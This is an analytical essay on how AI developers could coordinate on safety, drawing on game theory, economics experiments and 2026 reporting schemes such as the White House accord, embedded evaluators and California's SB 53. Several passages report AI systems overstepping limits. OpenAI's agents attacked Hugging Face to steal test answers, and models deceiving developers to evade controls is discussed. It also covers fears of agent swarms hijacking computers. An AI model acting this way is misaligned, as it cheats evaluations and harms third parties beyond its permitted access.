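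Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition under which restraint unravels completely, however rare the committed racers are. At every possible cost, the chance that a rival has a lower cost, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, is at least as large as that cost. In the example, a rival has a 50% chance of a cost below 4, and the loss from being left behind is 10, so the product is 5, which is more than 4. The condition also holds at every other cost.

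The number of developers who are nearly committed to racing matters most. Suppose the chance of a committed racer is still 5%, but every other developer's cost is between 4 and 8. A 5% risk justifies racing only up to a cost of 0.88, and no uncommitted developer has a cost that low, so there is an equilibrium in which they all hold back. The gap in developers' costs stops a race from spreading, just as a gap in people's requirements stopped a riot from spreading in Granovetter's crowd. Such a gap also helps explain why trust could work in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm either would stop if its rival did or would never stop, with no types in between.

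The chain also depends on both developers being unsure of each other's costs. Suppose one developer's cost becomes common knowledge before either chooses. In the original example, that developer can hold back whenever its cost is at least 0.88, and its rival, knowing this, then has no reason to race unless it is a committed racer. Both hold back about 85% of the time in this equilibrium, compared with never when both costs are private. A developer that convincingly revealed its reasons for restraint could therefore make restraint possible for both, without learning anything about its rival.

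Even unenforceable talk can help if committed racers are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which the most and least aggressive countries send a conciliatory message, while those in between send a hostile one. If both countries send hostile messages, both hold back, because each has shown that it isn't a committed racer. If the messages differ, both build. If both are conciliatory, the peaceful types trust each other, because any country in between, which would have spread fear, would have sent a hostile message. The chance of an arms race can fall from 100% to almost zero. But this works only if the countries interpret the messages this way, and there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore them.

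## What publishing aggregate compliance can and cannot do

Developers may ignore one another's messages, but a record of what their rivals have already done is harder to dismiss. Suppose a public body announces every quarter how many of the six developers in the earlier example have adopted a safety measure. This is an aggregate report because it gives only the number, whereas a named report would list the companies. The measure needs four contributors and benefits only those who contribute, as in version (a). A developer that thinks each of the others is 30% likely to contribute expects to lose 0.35 by joining, so it stays out. When it reads that three others have already joined, joining becomes worth 3, so it joins. The remaining two developers then have the same reason to join.

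Counting compliant companies takes few resources, but publishing the count can persuade more companies to contribute only if several conditions hold. The readers must be conditional contributors. They must believe the count, and believe that their rivals have read it and believe it too. The count must be high enough to change at least one reader's mind, the companies in it must keep complying, and readers must not need to know which companies they are.

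### Readers who are waiting for others

It is fairly safe to assume that some developers would contribute if others did, given the experiments on conditional contributors and the conditions that AI companies have set. A published count won't change the behavior of developers that would race whatever their rivals did, or of those that would adopt the measure alone.

A more serious limit is that publishing an accurate count can't start compliance. If every developer will comply only after at least one other has, the published count is zero, and each developer learns that it was right to wait. One of them has to comply first without waiting for a report, and publishing the count then only ensures that the others notice.

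### How accurate the count has to be

Suppose the count includes three other developers, each of which really complies with probability a, independently of the others. A developer reading the count expects nobody else to join. In version (a), joining then pays off only if all three really comply, which has probability a³. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, this probability must be at least 25%, so a must be at least 63%. If the measure needs all six developers, the reader is relying on five others, and a must be at least 76%.

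Those are low standards for an audit. They are lower still when the count includes more contributors than the reader needs. If the reader needs three others and sees four, one entry can be false, so each entry has to be only 46% reliable. If it sees five, the requirement falls to 36%. Expensive measures require more reliable entries. At a cost of 3, each entry has to be 91% reliable when the reader needs all three of the developers in the count, and 94% when it needs all five.

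The errors may not be independent, because companies might all be answering the same badly designed questionnaire. If the entries are either all right or all wrong, the reader needs only a 25% chance that they are right, but adding entries no longer makes the count more reliable.

Self-reported compliance deserves particular suspicion. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had students in groups of five grade their own and one another's behaviour in a game about a shared risk, using the German school scale on which 1 is very good and 6 is insufficient. When they graded after all the contributions were in, the students gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received an average of 3.6 from the others. A company reporting on its own safety work may be no more objective. Anonymity makes this worse, because a rival that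 knows a company hasn't really complied can't tell whether the published count includes that company, so it can't easily challenge the number.

### Knowing that the others know

Even an accurate count that every developer believes may not be enough to get them to contribute if each reads it in private. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) explains why with the example of two colleagues, a man and a woman, separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement calls out to invite them for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. If he isn't sure that she heard, he stays on the bus. If he sees her look up, he knows that she heard, but he may still stay on because he can't tell whether she knows that he heard. If he learned that she does, a similar doubt would remain about whether she knows he learned it.

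The two of them lack common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe argues that public ceremonies, rallies and media events are valuable partly because they create common knowledge. A person in the crowd hears the message and can also see everyone else hearing it. Chwe also found that companies selling products people want more when others have them tend to advertise on the most popular television programmes, and pay extra per viewer to do so.

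Separate conversations between companies are a poor substitute for publishing aggregate compliance. In a model by Chwe, each person will act only if enough others do, and tells only their contacts how many that is. For example, four developers, A, B, C and D, might each be willing to contribute if two others did. A and C each talk to both B and D, but A and C never talk to each other, and neither do B and D. A therefore knows of three willing developers, including itself, which is enough. But A doesn't know whether C is willing. If C were unwilling, B would know of only two willing developers, itself and A, and would stay out. Because A can't rule this out, it stays out too, and the other three do the same for the same reason.

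Now suppose that A, B and C all talk to one another and D talks only to C. There are still four conversations, but A, B and C now have the same information and know that they share it, so those three can go ahead. A well-publicised count gives all developers this kind of shared knowledge. It is also easier to arrange for six companies than for a crowd of protesters, because six chief executives can hear the number together in one room.

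### Why a public number carries extra weight

A public announcement influences people more than a private tip of the same quality. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large population in which each person tries to choose a number close to some unknown true value and also close to what everyone else chooses. Everyone sees the same public estimate, y, and each person also has a private estimate, x. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public estimate has precision α, the private ones have precision β, and people put a weight of r on matching one another, each person chooses

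[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

If the public estimate y and the private estimate x are equally precise and people don't care about matching, they give each a weight of 50%. If r is 0.75, they give the public estimate 80%, even though it is no more accurate. This is reasonable because each person knows that the others have seen y but not x, so y is the better guide to what the others will choose.

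When the public estimate is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake. With r at 0.75, a public estimate one eighth as precise as the private ones makes the average squared error a third larger than it would be with no public estimate. The error doesn't fall back to that level until the public estimate is half as precise as the private ones.

This result is a somewhat weaker argument against transparency than its reputation suggests. In the model, more precise public information does harm only if r is above a half and the public estimate is less than one eighth as precise as the private ones. For this reason, the economist Lars Svensson called the model "actually pro-transparency" in a 2006 comment. Morris and Shin also show that better public information always helps people who have no private information. AI developers probably know little about how carefully rivals follow their own safety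 rules, so publishing even a rough count is likely to help.

However, because each developer's choice is all or nothing, a wrong count can be self-fulfilling. Suppose only one of the six has adopted the measure in version (a), but the public body mistakenly announces four. Each of the other five can then adopt it, believing that at least three others have, and all six end up contributing. Conversely, if four developers comply but the announced count is one, each of the four may conclude that it is alone and drop out. A public body might exaggerate the count deliberately to encourage adoption, but this would probably work only once.

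### Publicity without compliance

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies used publicity in roughly the way Chwe describes. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

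The statement was well designed to make an opinion common knowledge. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so employees at each company could see that senior people at its rivals shared their concern. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an early tally of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 4% of the three workforces combined. He found xAI conspicuously missing.

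None of this shows whether any company has adopted a costly safety measure. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the statement contains no request to slow down now, and that a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories told her they don't want a pause. An employee can sign it and keep making the next model more capable. A rival that reads the list learns something about what people at the other companies want, which may make it less likely to suspect that they would never stop, but it learns much less about what those companies will do. It is also hard to tell why other employees didn't sign, since some may disagree and others may be cautious or busy.

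### Which counts help

A count of compliant companies avoids that problem. In version (a), a higher count brings in more contributors. In version (b), where the measure still needs four developers but all six benefit, a higher count can deter them. An undecided developer that treats the published count as final has a reason to join only if the count is exactly three, because its decision then determines whether the measure succeeds. If the count is two, the measure would fail even if the developer joined, and if it is four, the developer would benefit without joining.

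Readers may not treat the count as final, because other developers will read it too. The next table assumes that developers already complying will continue, and that each of the others, apart from the reader, joins independently with the same probability. It shows which values of that probability make joining worthwhile for the reader.

| Other developers already complying | (a) Contributors benefit | (b) Everyone benefits |
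|---|---|---|
| **None** | 36% or more | 42% to 76% |
| **One** | 24% or more | 29% to 71% |
| **Two** | 9% or more | 10% to 64% |
| **Three** | any | 50% or less |
| **Four or five** | any | never |

A count of two is therefore less discouraging than it looks, because a reader needs only a modest hope that someone else will react to it. In version (b), the acceptable range is also wider than with a count of zero or one. The reader's hope depends on common knowledge, since a developer that thought only it had seen the figure would have no reason to expect anyone else to respond.

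Even the ideal count of three leaves the other three developers in version (b) in a game of chicken over who contributes. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each joins with a probability of 50%. There is then a one in eight chance that nobody joins and the measure fails, even though every developer has read an accurate and encouraging report. There is also a 50% chance that more than one joins, in which case at least one contribution is unnecessary.

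Morris and Shin find something similar in a variant of their model in which people do better by differing from one another, and so give too much weight to their private information and too little to the public estimate. A public body could try to avoid the problem by announcing only that the measure had not yet reached its threshold, without saying how far off it was. But this would also hide the good news when one more contributor would be enough.

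### What groups do with better feedback

Several experiments have compared groups that see everyone's choices with groups that see only a summary. *Coordination and Information in Critical Mass Games* (Devetag, 2003) used a game in which an action pays only if enough players choose it. Seven people each picked a number from 1 to 7, and a number paid its face value if at least that many people had picked it. Choosing 1 always paid 1, while choosing 7 paid 7 if everyone did it and nothing otherwise. Each group played 14 rounds.

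| What players saw after each round, besides their own payoff | Groups that reached the best outcome |
|---|---|
| **All seven choices, without names** | 7 of 12 |
| **All seven choices, with a bonus for each extra person on the same number** | 9 of 12 |
| **The median choice** | 0 of 5 |
| **Nothing else** | 0 of 5 |

Most of the groups that saw only the median settled on 3 or 4. Players could use the median to match one another, but they couldn't tell from it that two or three people were already trying for 7. With the full list, players could choose 7 as a signal and expect others to notice. Some groups climbed one step at a time, including one where the most common choice was 3 for five rounds, then 4, 5, 6 and finally 7. In the groups that succeeded without the bonus, players who had just earned nothing chose 7 in 40% of the cases Devetag counted, compared with 18% in the groups that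 failed.

That last finding limits how far the result applies to AI. A player who was earning nothing gave up little by signalling, while a developer that delays a model to encourage its rivals takes a loss each time. According to Devetag, the full list only sped up the collapse in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, where high choices cost money. A full list shows players the discouraging choices as clearly as the encouraging ones.

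Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *Observability and overcoming coordination failure in organizations*, compared smaller groups whose members saw everyone's effort with groups whose members saw only the lowest. Four "employees" each chose an effort from 0 to 40 in steps of 10. Each unit of effort cost the employee 5, and for the first ten rounds everyone received a bonus of 6 for each unit of the group's lowest effort. At that rate, raising effort was worthwhile only if each of the other three employees was at least 94% likely to raise theirs too. Most groups got stuck at low effort, and the type of feedback made no visible difference.

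The experimenters then raised the bonus to 10, which reduced the required confidence from 94% to 79%. Many people in both kinds of group immediately tried a higher effort. The lowest effort kept rising over the following rounds in the groups that saw everyone's effort, but rose once and then stalled in the others. The people who held their groups back behaved much the same in both. But those who had chosen a higher effort than them reduced it by 75% more, on average, when they could see only the lowest effort. They couldn't tell whether one person was holding the group back or all three others were.

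Brandts and Cooper conclude that managers should publicise even unsuccessful attempts to improve things, so that the people making them know they aren't alone. For AI developers, this means that if four out of six comply, "not everyone complies yet" is a bad thing to publish. Averages are also risky because they can hide how many companies comply. Six companies that each do half of what a standard requires have the same average as three that do everything and three that do nothing, but only the second group may be one company short of success.

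Berninghaus and Ehrhart's *Coordination and information* also found that the strategies people settled on depended crucially on the information they received. In these experiments, showing how many people had made each choice, without naming them, was enough to help, at least in small groups where success was already worth the risk.

Aggregate compliance can be published only if someone supplies the information. In *Overcoming coordination failure in a critical mass game*, players chose an action and then decided whether to disclose it to their group. No group escaped from a bad outcome when disclosure was expensive, but half did when it was cheap. Disclosure is expensive for companies that have to reveal trade secrets to prove their compliance. A public body that checks compliance confidentially and publishes only the result would reduce that expense.

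### Last quarter's compliance

A count describes past compliance, but a developer deciding whether to contribute needs to know whether others will comply in the coming months. If each compliant developer continues with probability c, the accuracy condition applies to a × c. A developer relying on three others in version (a) needs that product to be at least 63%. So even if the entries are 90% reliable, each compliant developer must be at least 70% likely to continue.

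Whether that is realistic depends on the measure. Compliance with a security standard is likely to last, because a company that has rebuilt its systems has little reason to undo the work. But a company must decide on each delay separately, and one that held back a model in the spring, when it was behind anyway, may not hold back another in the autumn, when it is ahead.

The evidence is mixed on whether cooperation lasts after incentives weaken. Once Brandts and Cooper's groups were cooperating well, cutting the bonus from 10 to 6 did not reduce their effort. But in van Huyck and colleagues' much larger groups, cooperation collapsed within a few rounds when effort became costly again. Six AI companies are closer in number to Brandts and Cooper's groups of four students, but those students played under fixed rules and did not have to respond to a competitor's breakthrough.

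Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed in two stages and saw everyone's first contribution before making their second. Groups that ended up doing well gave an average of 12.6 chips per person in the first stage, while those that did badly gave 5.8. Part of this gap is automatic, because first-stage chips counted towards the total. But low first contributions also led others to cut back in the second stage. An early report can therefore deter conditional contributors as well as encourage them. A promise would be more direct evidence of future conduct than a compliance count, provided there was some reason to believe it.

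### Counts and names

A count is enough for a developer that cares only how many others comply, but it may not be enough for one worried about a particular rival. If three of the other five comply and the developer has no idea which three, there is a 60% chance that its closest rival is among them, well above the critical belief of 25% under the payoffs from the original two-developer game. If the measure costs 3 instead of 1, the critical belief is 75%, and the developer would want to see a count of at least four.

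Naming developers also helps settle who should comply next. When three of six developers comply and the measure needs one more, a named report shows everybody which three have not. If one of those three is far larger than the other two, customers, officials and the existing contributors will all expect that company to go next, and the company will know this.

Publishing names rather than a count matters even more for how a group can respond to a defector. If the count falls from five to four, the remaining contributors know that somebody has left, but they can respond only by stopping too, which hurts the developers that stayed. If names are published, they can leave the defector out of shared research, and customers or regulators can pressure that company alone. Being able to single out the defector matters most when a developer gains by leaving, as in a prisoner's dilemma or in version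 (b) with five contributors. In a pure assurance game, contributors want to stay as long as the others do, so a count is closer to being enough.

Shame can have less effect than people expect, though. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment tested the method of the Paris climate agreement, in which countries announce their own targets and review one another's progress. The 195 students played in groups of five, and each student had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only when the group contributed everything. Each player would still earn the most individually by keeping all their chips.

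Each group chose a target, then the players made pledges and contributed in two stages. Everyone could see what each of the others had pledged and given, listed under a letter from A to E. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another, after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

Players who expected to be graded set more ambitious targets and pledged more, but they didn't contribute much more. Grading at the end worked best. It raised average contributions by 19%, which was just short of statistical significance, and reduced the average chance of losing the €20 from 84% to 62%. In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges.

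Groups failed mainly because some players gave little. Barrett and Dannenberg counted as a free rider anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The most successful groups averaged 0.09 free riders and the least successful averaged 1.66. The conditional contributors could see who the free riders were and give them a bad grade, but they had no way to make them give more.

This doesn't prove that names are useless, because the players could see individual contributions even in the version without grades. The experiment measured the effect of adding criticism to a named report, not of adding names to a count. The letters also protected the players from embarrassment outside the laboratory, whereas a company's customers, employees and insurers may all read a record published under its name. But a company that expects public criticism can avoid it by refusing to take part or by choosing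 an easy definition of compliance. A voluntary named report may therefore attract fewer companies than an anonymous count.

A total that covers only six companies gives them little privacy, which is the usual argument for leaving names out. Each company knows whether it complies, so if the count is five, the one that doesn't comply knows that all the others do. If the count falls by one in the same quarter that a company suddenly brings forward a release, it will be easy to guess which company stopped complying. Aggregation protects companies much better in an industry with hundreds of them.

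Publishing names also creates a risk for the public. Brandts and Cooper point out that competitors who can observe each other's individual actions could more easily coordinate on things other than safety, such as high prices, although the experimental evidence on this is mixed. A report for AI developers would therefore need to identify who meets a safety standard without revealing their prices, customers or product plans.

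An intermediate arrangement would let the companies see which of them had complied while the public saw less. For example, the authority running the registry of advance response plans that Mengesha proposes could publish the scenarios the plans respond to but restrict the plans to the organisations involved. A similar arrangement for compliance would let each developer check on its closest rival and would create common knowledge among the companies whose choices matter. Customers and voters would exert much less pressure, however, so a company that complied only to protect its public reputation would have less reason to do so.

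## Reporting schemes in practice

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. It should be easy to count how many have done so by then. But a company can hire an auditor and change nothing else, so even if all six keep the promise, their rivals might gain little assurance. Existing reporting schemes differ in what they count, who checks it and how much outsiders can read. Only the older schemes have run long enough to show whether conduct changed.

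### The September calls to slow down

The promise came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce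 the risk.

Altman and Musk backed the call, while President Trump dismissed the concerns and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The only commitment in Amodei's plan was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

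### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four layers of controls and audits:

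1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

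The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump told reporters it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, so two companies could comply after very different audits.

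None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The findings go to a committee of the company's board. A rival can learn that an audit took place but may never learn whether the company passed.

The accord also sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, so all six signatories could comply fully while training their next models as quickly as possible. The accord may well make those models safer, but a developer wondering whether its competitors would join a delay should learn almost nothing from seeing all six comply. The signatories don't include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

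Enforcement of the accord was vague from the start. Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, but nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. A week later, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He mentioned existing product-liability law as one basis for this, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

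The accord had no deadlines until December, so before then a company could do nothing without being late. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies then accepted. By 31 December, each must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

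These deadlines make the accord easier to monitor, but they mostly concern preparations. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company with low standards could meet the January deadline more easily than one with high standards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to test most models from outside the company, shortly before release. An evaluator with employee-like access can also examine how the company trains a model and uses it internally, and ask staff about problems. Altman promised on 12 September, the same day Amodei did, that OpenAI would also provide this kind of access.

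Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started work on these terms. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ a great deal. The details below come mainly from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

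| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | risks, incidents and safety practices | no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
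| **METR at OpenAI** | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | one training run in the first phase |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | the internal workings of models during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't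 be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That fairly describes a pilot, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly.

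ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets them, because the accord requires only an independent assessment. OpenAI could therefore appear in a published count of companies complying with the accord, but not in a count of companies providing employee-like access. Whoever defines what is counted has a lot of influence over how encouraging the number looks.

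None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a more important gap for a developer that wants assurance about its rivals. Mowshowitz calls such checking the primary job of an embedded evaluator. The projects may well reveal dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models, but Anthropic or Google couldn't use them to find out whether OpenAI was honouring an agreement to slow down.

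### Who picks the evaluators and what they can publish

Both companies choose their own evaluators. In many cases, OpenAI also approves individual members of the research teams, and it can choose which of its staff they speak to, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes. Some screening is reasonable when evaluators will see valuable secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out its toughest critics.

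Money creates another conflict of interest. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

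Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. If one of them publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the work is unfinished, the findings are dull or Anthropic has blocked them. Evaluators in the higher tiers can publish without approval and can publicly challenge redactions. Transluce will list the access it requested from OpenAI and what OpenAI refused. These rights preserve much of a report's value even if the company withholds some evidence, because readers learn that it did.

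METR's November report on how much Anthropic's development had sped up shows what this kind of scrutiny can reveal, though Anthropic redacted much of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what caused the speedup might show others how to go faster. METR did this work separately from the embedded scheme.

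The report probably gave Anthropic's rivals less reason to slow down. That doesn't make publishing it a mistake, since assurance that rests on ignorance won't last. Accurate information about competitors isn't always reassuring, though supporters of transparency sometimes write as if it were.

One-off reports also become outdated quickly because companies are moving so fast. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's six-week and four-month projects don't meet that standard, though they could be a first step towards it.

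The evaluators have clearly changed what some AI companies allow outsiders to do. Within about two months of Amodei's essay, two leading companies had agreed to let outsiders work on their premises and publish at least some of what they found. There is no comparable evidence that the evaluators have made either company develop AI more slowly.

### Scoring companies from public evidence

Researchers can also score companies without access to internal information. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company against a detailed rubric for the commitments, based on what the company had publicly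 disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only 53%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A company that has excellent security but doesn't discuss it gets the same zero as one that has none, so these scores don't prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected. Other promises are easier to check. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for example, includes a promise to develop tools for determining whether a company's system created a particular piece of audio or video, and anyone can see whether such a tool is available.

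A list of participants would have included all 16 companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each company on the list had a 53% chance of doing what it promised. A developer that needs three others to contribute would then have only a 15% chance of getting them, below the 25% minimum it needs in version (a) of the six-developer example. A rubric score isn't a probability, but the gap between signing and visibly complying is large enough to make signatures weak evidence of compliance.

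The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that names and grades companies. Independent experts assess them in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The editions of July and December 2025 gave these overall grades:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ |
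| **OpenAI** | C | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C− | C |
| **xAI** | D | D |
| **Meta** | D | D |
| **Zhipu AI (later Z.ai)** | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | not graded | D− |

Four of the seven companies graded in both editions got a higher grade in the second, and none got a lower one. Public grading may have prompted the improvement, but the editions were only five months apart, the institute changed some of its indicators, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing what it was already doing. No company got better than a D in either edition for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

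The survey adds useful detail, but it relies on the companies' own accounts. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that government institutes and independent groups, including METR and Apollo Research, had tested early versions and final candidates of its o3 model before release. The testers can confirm or deny an answer like that, but nobody outside the company can easily check a statement about how much it spends on safety.

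### Reporting laws in California and Europe

Unlike a survey, a law can make companies report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must, if their annual revenue is above $500 million, publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading developer but more than the accord provides for.

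SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report, from 1 January 2027, with anonymised, aggregate information on the critical safety incidents that companies have reported to it. The attorney general must publish a similar one on reports from whistleblowers.

Both reports will count problems rather than companies that comply, and a count of problems is harder to interpret. If the number of reported incidents rises from five to ten, companies may have become more careless or more honest, or they may be running more AI agents.

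Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably have to qualify under the category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. An official count using SB 53's definition could be far smaller.

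The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines public names with confidential details. Companies can sign it to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The list of signatories is public, so anyone can see that Meta refused and that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Before releasing one of the most capable models, companies that sign this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and they must usually involve independent evaluators. But they need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

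A developer that reads the list therefore can't judge for itself how carefully a rival complies, and has to trust the AI Office to notice failures and act on them. That trust has some basis, since breaking the AI Act's rules for these models can lead to a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects convincingly.

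### The Paris Agreement's collective report

The best-known aggregate report in international politics is the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement. Every five years, countries assess their collective progress towards the agreement's climate goals. The stocktake doesn't rank countries or identify those that have done too little. Its results are supposed to inform each country's next pledge.

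The first stocktake, which ended in December 2023, found that countries were not collectively on track, but that fully implementing their pledges would limit warming to between 2.1 and 2.8°C. Some projections from before the agreement had put warming at about 4°C. More than nine in ten countries then missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new pledges.

The pledges that did arrive were only slightly more ambitious. The UN Environment Programme estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* that fully implementing the pledges would lead to warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C, compared with 2.6 to 2.8°C in the previous year's report. About 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method, and the programme expected the United States' withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C.

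It is hard to say how much of this the stocktake caused. Almost every country takes part, so there is no similar group outside it for comparison, and cheaper solar panels and batteries would have changed some pledges anyway. Countries also report their own emissions and policies by name under another part of the agreement, so the Paris record can't show what an anonymous total would achieve alone.

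The disappointing response fits the theory of public reports. A country that learns that the world is far from its goal hasn't learned that its own contribution would be decisive, or that others are about to contribute more. Six AI companies would interpret a total much more easily than 195 countries do, but they would need it far more often than every five years, since five years before December 2026 OpenAI hadn't yet released ChatGPT.

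### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides a closer parallel to the White House accord. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of stricter regulation. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of conduct on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. Members assessed their own progress, and for years the programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties for falling short.

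King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. The comparison allowed for differences such as factory size and the kind of chemicals made. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

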